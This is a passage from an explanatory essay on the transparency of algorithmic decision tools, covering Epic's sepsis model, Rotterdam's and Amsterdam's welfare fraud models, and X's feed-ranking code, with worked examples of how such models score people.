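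All of this comes from a single hospital, and results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests. Wong and colleagues list several studies as finding poor performance, including one by Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) in two county emergency departments.

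A reader of the formula could have discovered only part of this. The formula included antibiotics, and a doctor who saw them in the list of features might well have asked whether the alarm would only go off once treatment had begun. The billing codes were part of the training data's history, not the formula, so finding them required tracing that history. Neither source showed the size of the damage, which took thousands of patient records with accurate times to measure. Singh told Contagion, in *Evaluation of sepsis prediction tool raises questions about proprietary tools*, that a confidential information sheet is hard to trust without independent evaluation, since the developer alone decides what goes into it.

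### A more accurate version that is harder to read

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which Wong and colleagues say addresses the earlier methodological problems. It also lets each hospital adjust the parameters to its own past patients. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it for live predictions, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

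Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 stays and emergency visits at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. When they counted only the scores from before clinicians showed any suspicion, the new version's AUC was 0.80 to 0.90. This is a real improvement on the old version, which had done no better than chance in the same kind of test. The new version typically flagged the cases it caught 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians did.

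False alarms are still a burden. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. A hospital that wants to catch sepsis within the next 12 hours would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the study excluded 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so its figures omit patients whose sepsis nobody treated, who most need an alarm. The study did not examine whether the alerts save lives.

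The new version instead uses gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the heart rate is above 110, and ends in a number. In boosting, the learning algorithm fits small trees one after another, each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and the model adds up their numbers. A high heart rate can count in many of these trees, by an amount that depends on the answers to other questions, so it no longer has a single weight that anyone, including Epic, could read. Even if Epic published every tree, readers could still be unsure of the criteria, so some of the first version's secrecy has probably become opacity in the second.

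Local adjustment also makes tracing harder. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan would need to set its threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. A record that "the Epic Sepsis Model, version 2" gave a patient a score of 20 therefore means little without the hospital's own parameters and the data behind them.

Checking an alarm's accuracy means comparing its scores with patients' outcomes, which doesn't require understanding the model. An editorial published with the 2021 study warned that more complex models might present "insurmountable barriers" to local validation, but this was too pessimistic for the well-staffed institutions in the 2026 study. Wong and colleagues note, however, that health systems commonly adopt such tools without validating them themselves.

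### The federal label and its removal

For a short time, federal rules helped hospitals that could not run such tests. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health record software, and hospitals rely on this certification to take part in some Medicare programmes. In 2023, the Biden administration introduced a rule called HTI-1. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that, from January 2025, the rule required certified products with predictive tools to give users 31 "source attributes" for each tool. These covered who had built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, the data it had learned from, how well it performed, and how the developer had validated it and would maintain it. ONC also called this list a "model card".

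The list was mainly useful for tracing. A hospital would have learned about the billing codes from a candid entry on the training data, and would have learned whose definition of sepsis the developer had used from an entry on validation. But the performance figures would still have been the developer's own, which were 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. A careful buyer would have known from the label what to ask, but would not have learned what the Michigan researchers found.

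On 22 December 2025, under the Trump administration, the agency proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would abolish the duty. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* gives two reasons: the agency thought the model cards had not been shown to be clinically useful, and it wanted to follow the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The first reason would be stronger if the duty had been in force for more than a year.

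ONC issued the final rule on 26 October 2026. It removed 14 of the 60 certification criteria, though it had proposed to remove 34, as Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. It still removed the model card requirement, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect 60 days after publication, on 27 December 2026, except for a few amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027. After that, what a hospital learns about a predictive tool will depend on its contract, the vendor's goodwill and its own tests.

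### Trade secrets and gaming

New York City school officials avoided telling parents how their admissions lottery worked by citing the two usual arguments for secrecy, trade secrets and the fear that people would game the system. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg discuss the case and find both arguments weaker than they sound.

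Uber drivers have organised online to game the company's system for assigning work, but Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only under four conditions. The model must use imperfect stand-ins for what the decision-maker wants to know, people must be able to change the disclosed features, changing them must take little effort or money, and the change must improve the score without improving the person's real eligibility. A borrower who pays bills on time because the lender counts missed payments is not gaming the model. A patient cannot fake a laboratory result and has no reason to, so this defence of secrecy hardly applies to a sepsis alarm.

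Trade secrecy is a better argument here. It is meant to let a company recover the cost of an invention before competitors copy it. When a public body pays for a custom-made model, the contract already covers that cost, but Epic sells a standard product in a commercial market, where Cofone and Strandburg accept that the concern can be justified. They still object that the usual legal limits on trade secrets don't work well for such models. The law normally allows rivals to take a product apart or invent it independently, but neither is practical when they can't see the model running and only the vendor and its customers hold the data it uses. The secret can therefore last far longer than the investment justifies.

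The other problem is that secrecy rewards useful inventions only if buyers can tell which ones are useful. Economists use the term "credence goods" for products whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them, and Cofone and Strandburg put decision-making models in this group. The sepsis alarm is an example, since hundreds of hospitals adopted it and the first independent validation came three years after its release. A rival might have gained something from Epic's weights, but it is hard to see what it would have gained from an honest count of missed cases. The EU's Court of Justice has had to weigh trade secrets against a person's right to an explanation in a dispute over credit scoring.

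### An error profile, worked through

Cofone and Strandburg base their proposal on the relation between a principal and an agent, in which the agent acts on the principal's behalf but may pursue its own interests. They treat the public as the principal, and those who build and use decision-making models as its agents. An agent can claim trade secrecy to hide bias or sloppy work as easily as to protect a real secret, so the public needs a sign of trouble that it can check before the secrecy is lifted. Cofone and Strandburg propose using the model's error profile, which shows how its errors are distributed across groups of people. Publishing this profile doesn't reveal the formula or anything that a person could exploit.

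A hypothetical hospital has 10,000 admissions, and 2,000 of the patients need an interpreter. Its alarm has almost exactly the error rates that the first Epic model had at Michigan.

| Patients | With sepsis | Missed | Without sepsis | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interpreter needed | 560 | 350 (62.5%) | 7,440 | 1,265 (17%) |
| Interpreter needed | 140 | 119 (85%) | 1,860 | 316 (17%) |
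| All | 700 | 469 (67%) | 9,300 | 1,581 (17%) |

The bottom row shows that the alarm is poor, but not that it is much worse for some patients than for others. The gap in missed cases is 22.5 percentage points. Its standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce, is √(0.625 × 0.375 / 560 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 140), or about 3.6 points, so chance does not plausibly explain the gap.

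Under the test Cofone and Strandburg propose, a disparity like this creates a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the hospital or the vendor can try to rebut. They might show that nurses take fewer measurements when no interpreter is available, in which case the hospital needs to change practice on the ward. Or the model may count recorded illnesses, and so treat patients with sparse records as healthy. An auditor could check this in a logistic regression by reading a few weights, but with boosted trees would have to add illnesses to test records and see how the scores changed.

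The example is invented, and Wong and colleagues found no major disparities by age, sex, race or ethnicity for the second Epic model. An imbalance between missed cases and false alarms is also supposed to raise the presumption, but it is a less reliable sign for an alarm because the hospital can change the balance by moving the threshold. The imbalance may only reflect how the hospital weighs one error against the other.

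A bigger weakness is that somebody has to decide what counts as an error. The first Epic model had an AUC of 0.87, 0.62 or 0.47 on the same patients, depending only on the cut-off time. A vendor that defined the outcome by billing codes and set the cut-off at the moment of treatment could publish a reassuring error profile without stating anything false. For error profiles to work as a trigger, a regulator would have to fix the outcome definition and the cut-off time in advance, and preferably have someone other than the vendor count the errors.

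### What to disclose, and to whom

A vendor can disclose useful information without publishing everything. Cofone and Strandburg distinguish between the people a model makes decisions about, the general public and commercial competitors, and they recommend giving each audience what it can use, in stages if necessary. For a sepsis alarm, the vendor could publish the error profile, give hospitals the description of the training data and the list of features, and give the weights to an auditor bound by confidentiality. Epic says its customers can already see the formula, the accuracy figures and the information about training. It offers none of this to anyone without a customer's access, so independent checks depend on the customers. Both Michigan studies and the 2026 validation took place at hospitals that used the model.

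Independent researchers have reported the second Epic model's type, its accuracy at four health systems, its false alarms and its blind spot in the first hour, all without a readable set of criteria. This supports Cofone and Strandburg's view that even an opaque model allows useful disclosure. They add that decision-makers choose how hard a model is to read, and that a readable one often performs almost as well. The sepsis studies can't show whether a readable model would have done so here. The second version is clearly more accurate than the first, but Epic introduced the trees together with local adjustment and other corrections, and any of these could account for the gain. Wong and colleagues did not test a logistic regression with the same corrections, so it is unclear how much accuracy, if any, hospitals gained by using a less readable model.

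## Two Dutch cities' welfare fraud models, one hard to read and one built to be read

From 2017, Rotterdam used a model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Like the second version of Epic's sepsis alarm, it consisted of gradient-boosted trees. Journalists later obtained the model, so the case shows how well outsiders can understand such a model once most of the secrecy is gone. Amsterdam tried something similar with Smart Check, which used a readable variant of the same method.

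A welfare fraud investigation can require recipients to hand over bank statements or let inspectors into their homes to count toothbrushes, and recipients have lost their benefits over small errors. Fraud models were already contentious in the Netherlands. According to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center, the authorities had used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

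### How 500 trees produce one score

Rotterdam's learning algorithm used records of people the city had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud". Suppose there are eight records, four of them labelled "fraud". Before the algorithm builds the first tree, each person's running total is zero, which the scorecard's formula 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns into a probability of 0.5. Each person's error is the true outcome (1 for fraud, 0 for no fraud) minus this probability, so it is 0.5 for the four with fraud and −0.5 for the others.

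The algorithm looks for the yes-or-no question that best separates the positive errors from the negative ones. In this example the question is "younger than 30?", because three of the four young people committed fraud and only one of the four older people did. The first tree gives each group a number, which is the sum of the group's errors divided by the sum of p × (1 − p) over its members. This number is 1 for the young and −1 for the old. The algorithm multiplies these numbers by a small learning rate, say 0.1, and adds them to the running totals. The young now have a probability of 0.525 and the old 0.475. The errors become 0.475 for a young person who committed fraud and −0.525 for a young person who did not. The algorithm fits the second tree to the new errors and repeats the process for each later tree.

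Rotterdam's model added up the results of 500 trees with up to nine questions each, for a total of up to 4,500 questions and 5,000 end values. If every tree had only one question, the model would still be fairly easy to read, since one could add up all the trees about age to see what age contributes. With several questions in a tree, the effect of one answer can depend on another. For example, an invented tree might first separate women from men. It adds 0.05 for women with children and subtracts 0.01 for women without. For men, it adds 0.04 if they have not passed a Dutch test and subtracts 0.02 if they have. Gender has no single effect in this tree, because being a woman rather than a man raises the score by 0.07 for a parent who has passed the test but lowers it by 0.05 for a childless person who has not.

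### What Rotterdam disclosed, partly by accident

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED brought the model to light. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe nearly two years of requests to governments across Europe in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. Rotterdam first released the training code, a list of the 315 input variables with their importance, its own evaluations and a handbook for data scientists, then the model file after months of negotiation. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam gave them this much access.

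Rotterdam refused to hand over the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. When the journalists inspected the code behind the charts, they found the actual records, without names or postcodes. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (Pulitzer Center, 2023), a WIRED article, reports that the records covered 12,707 people. The city confirmed that the disclosure "should not have happened". The records did not include the labels, so the journalists could see whom the city had investigated but not what the investigators had found.

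### Changing one attribute at a time

With the model file and the records, Braun and colleagues could run experiments. To test the effect of gender, they made two copies of the dataset, recorded everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and left all other variables alone. They scored both copies and counted the people above the high-risk line, which they set, as the city did, at the score that separated the top 10% of the real records. About 11.3% of the all-female copy and 9.0% of the all-male copy were above it. Being recorded as a woman therefore made people 1.25 times as likely to be in the high-risk group.

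They did this for all 315 variables. Where variables depended on each other, they changed them together, because a person whom the file lists as childless cannot also have two children. They found more than 130 such rules. They also compared real groups as they stood, which gives different answers:

| Characteristic | Comparison of real groups | Only this characteristic changed |
|---|---|---|
| Has not passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost 2 times as likely to be high-risk | More than 1.5 times as likely, compared with having passed it 720 days earlier |
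| Parent | A little over 2 times as likely as non-parents | About 10.9% high-risk when everyone has one child, against 10% in the real records |
| Woman | Average score 0.01 higher than men's | Average score almost 0.02 higher |

Most of the difference in scores between parents and non-parents disappears when only parenthood changes, so it must come mainly from other facts that go with being a parent, such as having been in a relationship. Changing only gender has a larger effect than the raw difference between men's and women's scores, because other characteristics lower women's scores or raise men's. An auditor who had compared only the scores of real men and women would have underestimated how much the model relied on gender.

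Language had the largest effect of these three. About 20 variables measured some aspect of it. When the journalists set everyone's Dutch to poor, people were 2.22 times as likely to be rated high-risk as when they set it to good. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selection by language to be indirect discrimination by origin. Rotterdam told the journalists it had also concluded that the language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for a migrant background.

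Age was the most important variable, and young people scored highest. The training data included only 52 people under 27, when about 880 were needed to match the welfare population, so the model had learned its strongest criterion from very few examples.

Several small changes to a person's record can together move them into the range the city might investigate. WIRED's article starts with a typical 30-year-old man at position 16,815 on a list of 30,000, where the city might investigate anyone above 27,000. Recording him as a woman moves him up 4,542 places, adding two children another 2,134, the end of a long relationship 3,267, and trouble paying bills 1,959, which puts him at 28,717. These positions are approximate because the journalists did not have the city's list and simulated one from the mean and spread of its scores. The size of each step also depends on the changes before it, so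 two children might move someone else a different number of places.

### What stayed hidden after the disclosure

Access to the model revealed facts that the city's descriptions had left out or got wrong. The system converted any free-text comment a caseworker entered about a person's attitude to 1 and an empty field to 0, so "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual did not mention that the comments affected a risk score. The city's entry in the national algorithm register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, states that the model did not use age, but the city's internal evaluations ranked age first.

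Some things remained unknown because the city withheld information. It did not release the labels, so Braun and colleagues could not test whether the model was wrong more often about women than about men, or whether the groups with high scores broke the rules more often. The city also declined to say in detail how it had selected the people in the training data. It had used random samples, tips and campaigns against particular groups. If tips about women were more accurate than the campaigns against men, the model would have learned to give women higher scores.

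The variable for a person's language used numerical codes, and about half of the people had the code 0. They were overrepresented in the high-risk group, but the city no longer knew what the code meant. Better records would have prevented this failure of traceability.

The model itself remains opaque. The experiments measure average effects over thousands of real and altered records, some of them improbable, such as people over 60 with small children, and do not yield criteria that someone could write down and apply to the next person. The 315 variables form 49,455 pairs, and the journalists could test only a few combinations, chosen partly from interviews with recipients. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), an independent committee that included an ombudsman concluded that the city could not meaningfully explain such a selection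 to a citizen. At most, the city could say how many of the model's trees had selected someone because of age and how many because of their living situation. The committee pointed out that nobody can realistically object to a reason like that. It recommended simpler methods, such as logistic regression, which would let the city give a reason in its letter such as "because your age is between A and B and you live in situation C".

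Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that examining the model's categories against the history of Dutch welfare would have revealed its biases before launch. This is convincing for language, because a list of variables is enough to raise concern. But the list could not have shown how much gender mattered, or that the model's treatment of parents had little to do with parenthood itself.

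Rotterdam's model also gained little accuracy from its complexity. According to the city's own evaluation, it was 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. Random checks found irregularities in about 21% of cases, so if the 50% refers to this hit rate, 1,000 investigations using the model would have found about 315 irregularities instead of 210. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's accuracy curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". That is too harsh if the model found 50% more cases, but the gain is small for a system that used 315 facts about each person, 54 of them caseworkers' subjective judgements.

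### Smart Check: one curve per feature

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening of welfare applications, in which a caseworker decides which ones to pass to investigators. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was less to catch fraudsters than to keep people out of debt, since recipients have to repay any money they were not entitled to.

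The city chose an explainable boosting machine. This method also fits small trees one after another to the remaining errors, but each tree may use only one feature. The algorithm fits a tree to the first feature, then one to the second, and goes round the features thousands of times in very small steps. At the end, it adds up all the trees for each feature, which gives one curve per feature. The whole model is then

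g(E[y]) = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + f15(x15)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, which is the probability p that an application merits investigation. The function g converts it to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the scale of z in the lender's scorecard. The constant b is the starting point, x1 to x15 are the applicant's 15 features, and each f is a curve. The scorecard is the special case in which all the curves are straight lines. A curve that bends can represent, for example, a second address making no difference but a third making one.

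Suppose, using invented values, that b is −0.4 and an applicant gets +0.5 for three addresses on file, +0.3 for an earlier benefit, −0.1 for their assets and zero for everything else. The sum is 0.3, which gives a probability of 0.574. Smart Check flagged applications above 0.56, so it would flag this one. With a single address, worth zero, the sum would be −0.2 and the probability 0.45. Anyone with the real curves could do this calculation for any applicant. They would not need Rotterdam's experiments, because having three addresses adds the same amount to every applicant's sum. The method also allows extra terms for selected pairs of features, which analysts plot as coloured grids, but each extra term makes the model a little harder to read.

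Smart Check's 15 features included assets, income, housing, earlier benefits and the number of addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes.

### Rudin's argument and the dispute over accuracy

The best-known argument for readable models is computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). Many organisations keep an opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation. Rudin objects that such an explanation cannot be entirely faithful to the model, because if it were, it could replace the model. If a simple explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the person affected cannot know which group they are in. A readable model avoids this problem because its explanation is the calculation that produced the score. It also lets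 staff notice a wrong entry or account for something the model leaves out.

The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate, and that in medicine or fraud detection the lost accuracy harms people too. An opaque model can use combinations of features that nobody thought of. Rudin replies that the trade-off is largely a myth for tabular data with meaningful columns, such as income or previous convictions. Many different models usually fit such data about equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one is readable. Rudin's claim assumes that analysts will study the data, correct it and redefine the features where necessary. Finding the best simple model can also take a lot of computing.

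The evidence on tabular data mostly supports Rudin. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues predicted deaths from pneumonia with a model made of additive curves and some pairs of features, the kind an explainable boosting machine produces. They found it about as accurate as far less readable methods. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) found that a weighted sum of two features, age and the number of previous convictions, predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, the American risk score. Both were right about two-thirds of the time. The objection has much more force for images, sound and text, where a single pixel or sample means nothing by itself and neural networks have a large and undisputed lead.

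Neither Dutch city tested Rudin's claim directly. Rotterdam's weak results are compatible with it, but poor labels or unpredictable behaviour would limit any model. In internal tests, Smart Check was 20% more accurate than Amsterdam's caseworkers, but it was not compared with opaque tree models. Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces an opaque model should also report the accuracy of a readable one. Rotterdam could easily have done this, because it had the data and the labels, and fitting a logistic regression to 12,707 records takes seconds.

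### Bias in the first tests

Amsterdam trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. To check it for bias, the city had to decide what counts as bias, and the first version of the model gave conflicting answers. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
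| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the last, where a larger share of the flags against them were mistaken. The city chose the second measure, reasoning that it spreads the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports says that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another when the groups' true rates differ. That claim is stronger than the mathematics of the COMPAS case supports, since a bad model can still improve on several measures at once.

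In 2022 the city ran the model on recent applications, and experts rechecked those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city then ran the same test on its caseworkers. Their mistakes were mostly against women and Dutch nationals.

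To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training data. In the standard version of this technique, each record gets the weight (share of its group × share of its label) / (share of records with both). Suppose half of the records belong to Western nationals and half to non-Western nationals, and investigators marked 40% of the Western records and 60% of the non-Western ones as meriting investigation. A Western record with that label counts 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 1.25 times, and a non-Western one 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 0.83 times. For records without the label, the weights are reversed. In the weighted data, half of each group is marked as meriting investigation, so features that merely indicate nationality no longer help the algorithm predict the label.

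When the city tested the reweighted model, the gap between Western and non-Western nationals had almost vanished. But full-time parents, whom the first model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, were now at a greater disadvantage. The city had not looked at how the model affected parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting for one characteristic could leave smaller groups, such as migrant women, worse off without anyone noticing.

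### The pilot and the reversal

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and its flags were barely more likely to be justified than theirs. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training records were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. The model's scores depend on the share of training records with that label. A score at the threshold of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27. If half of the training cases merited investigation but only 7% of real applications do, those odds must be multiplied by 0.07 / 0.93, which gives 0.096, or a probability of about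 9%. This assumes that the caseworkers' 7% was about right, and that applications that merited investigation and those that didn't otherwise looked the same as in training. The city could have dealt with this part of the problem by raising the threshold.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and even its size is uncertain. According to the city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports calculated its less favourable figures from group totals supplied by the city. The pilot's small size may explain part of the disagreement about bias. Suppose it had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%. That gap of 2.2 percentage points would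 have a standard error of 1.6 points, so it could easily be chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the gap would be 4.4 points with a standard error of 2.1, which is harder to dismiss as chance.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in late November 2023. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing but conceded that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. The city estimates that it spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from Deloitte.

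### What readable criteria could not show

Smart Check's readability helped some of the people who had to judge it. The journalists could make up an applicant and follow how the model scored them. An investigator who received a flagged application could see which facts had led to the flag and disagree with them. The Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, objected to features such as the year of birth, and the city removed them. A list of features would have been enough for these objections, though, and such a list is also available for an opaque model. The council still rejected the project in March 2022 because it considered profiling applicants disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

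The data scientists discovered the bias by counting mistakes in each group, not by reading the curves, which could not show it directly because nationality was not among the features. An auditor could do the same with any model, provided that someone has recorded people's nationality and checked the results. The journalists needed the city's help to do this because data protection law prevented the city from releasing individual records. They sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that this required trust, and that the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

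The reversal shows the limits of readability even more clearly. The reweighted model had almost no bias between nationalities in the earlier test but was biased against Dutch applicants in the pilot, although its curves were the same in both. Whether a model's mistakes fall evenly depends not only on its criteria but also on who applies and how investigators judge them.

The labels pose a deeper problem because they recorded past investigators' judgements, which the city admitted were open to interpretation. Suppose that among 100 applicants with three addresses, 30 had made real errors, but investigators who distrusted migrants in shared housing also marked 15 correct applications as suspicious. The model would learn a rate of 45% instead of 30%, and the curve would be about 0.65 too high at that point, more than enough to flag the applicant in the earlier example, who would otherwise have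 passed. The curve would still describe the model's criteria accurately, and it would look reasonable because having several addresses may well be a sign of a mistake.

A reader can sometimes spot such an error using independent knowledge of the subject. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and realised that hospitals had been giving these patients more intensive care. Amsterdam's only evidence of how many people with three addresses make mistakes was its own investigators' conclusions. Tests for bias have the same weakness if they rely on similar judgements to decide which flags were wrong. A better check would be to have reviewers investigate a random sample of applications without knowing the applicants' background or what the model predicted. Rotterdam investigated some people at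 random, but mixed the results with those from tips and campaigns when it trained its model.

### What the cities did next

Rotterdam stopped using its model before the journalists published anything. Pulitzer Center reports that the city paused it in 2021, after auditors found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of the data could lead to biased results. In 2023 the city was still working on a replacement that would be easy to explain and free of any appearance of bias, but it has since given up. According to the Algorithm Register entry, last changed in July 2024, the city could not rule out that the model used information related to origin, such as language skills.

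Amsterdam's council accepted the alderman's decision in the April after the pilot, and caseworkers again do the first screening. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who worked on Smart Check, described the city's plans for using AI to evaluate applicants as "Niente, zero, nada". The city's register entry for the model, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, lists it as out of use. The city last changed the entry in September 2025 but kept the claims from before the pilot that the model treats almost all groups more equally than staff do and is better at choosing whom to investigate.

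Whether the city was right to stop depends on what the model is compared with. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2025) argues in a blog post about the case, *The Limits of Ethical AI*, that the goal should be better overall results than the old procedure, with compensation for people whom the system wrongly classifies. By that standard, a biased model could still improve on biased caseworkers, but the pilot gave little sign that this one did. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the project, objects that returning to the caseworkers also meant choosing a biased process. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, adds that nobody systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but, by June 2025, had postponed it several times.

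## X's feed: published code and missing parts

The Dutch cities each relied on a single model, which outsiders could test once they had the file or the city's help. A social media feed is harder to check because several models and many rules and settings determine the order of posts, and the company keeps changing them. X, called Twitter until 2023, has published code for its main feed, For You, several times since March 2023. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), researchers at the University of St. Gallen who audited one of these releases, write that no other very large platform had published recommender code in such detail before.

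### How X assembles the feed

According to the description that X (2026) published with its code, the system first gathers candidate posts, some from a store of recent posts by accounts the user follows and others from a search through everyone else's posts. For the search, a neural network turns the user's past activity into a list of numbers and each post into another list of the same length. The system multiplies the lists number by number, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. If the lists had only two numbers, a post at (0.8, 0.3) would score 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75 for a user at (0.9, 0.1), and a post at (0.1, 0.9) would score only 0.18. Training sets these numbers, and none of them has a label such as "football".

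Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. For each remaining post, a ranking model predicts how likely this user is to like it, reply, repost it, block its author, report it and so on. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model released by Elon Musk's company xAI. The system combines the predictions in a weighted sum:

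score = w1 × P(like) + w2 × P(reply) + … + wn × P(report)

Each P is a predicted probability. Each w is a ranking weight that X's staff choose, unlike the model's internal parameters, which are set during training. Unwelcome reactions, such as reporting a post, have negative ranking weights.

The system then adjusts the scores. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned walkthrough of the August 2026 code, explains that a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps about 44%, and no later post keeps less than 25%. Posts by accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. The system picks 50 posts from a few thousand candidates, and a visibility check then drops some or hides them behind a warning. About 35 reach the user. In the last step, mixing, the system inserts advertisements and suggested accounts, and it may reorder the posts so that advertisements appear only beside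 suitable ones.

### Two posts and an unknown weight

Suppose the ranking model makes these invented predictions for one user:

| | Like | Reply | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A, a photograph of a sunset | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Post B, a provocative remark about an election | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.0002 |

Ignoring reports, if likes and replies both have a weight of 1, the sunset scores 0.21 and the remark 0.08. If a reply has a weight of 10 instead, the sunset scores 0.30 and the remark 0.35, so the remark comes first. With w as the weight of a reply, the scores are 0.20 + 0.01w for the sunset and 0.05 + 0.03w for the remark, so the order switches at w = 7.5. Someone who has the complete code but not the weights knows that the system adds up weighted predictions, but cannot tell which post the user will see first. X can make the feed favour arguments over sunsets by changing only the weights,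 not the formula.

### From the first release to May 2026

On 31 March 2023, five months after Musk bought the company, Twitter published much of the feed's source code. It announced a "new era of transparency" but withheld the training data and the models' parameters (mjtsai, 2023, *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*). It also left out most of the code for detecting posts that break the rules. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan considers the ranking weights the most important thing Twitter revealed. He points out that they were not in the code. Staff adjust them often, so Twitter stored them elsewhere and had to publish them separately. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, by ernests, gives the weights as 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author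 responded to.

The 2023 code also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for others. Narayanan warns against assuming this gave them two to four times as many readers, since reach also depends on how users respond to the posts.

In September 2025, X updated the same repository with a single change that added 65,319 lines and removed 3,195. The new code let Grok give posts labels such as spam, violent or low quality, and passed the labels to the filters and the ranking model. X published the code that fetches and uses these labels but not Grok's instructions, the label definitions or the ranking models. The code listed 30 ranking weights, all set to zero by default, and the feed loads the real values from elsewhere when it runs. With the published values, the sunset and the provocative remark would both score zero.

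X published a rewritten repository in January 2026. In its documentation, quoted in PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, X said it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb. A hand-engineered feature is a quantity that programmers decided to calculate, such as an author's reputation. The new ranking model learns what is relevant from the user's history of likes, replies and other actions. skills.sh's *X Algorithm Scoring* shows that the public code for the weighted sum contained only names such as "FAVORITE_WEIGHT" in place of the numerical weights.

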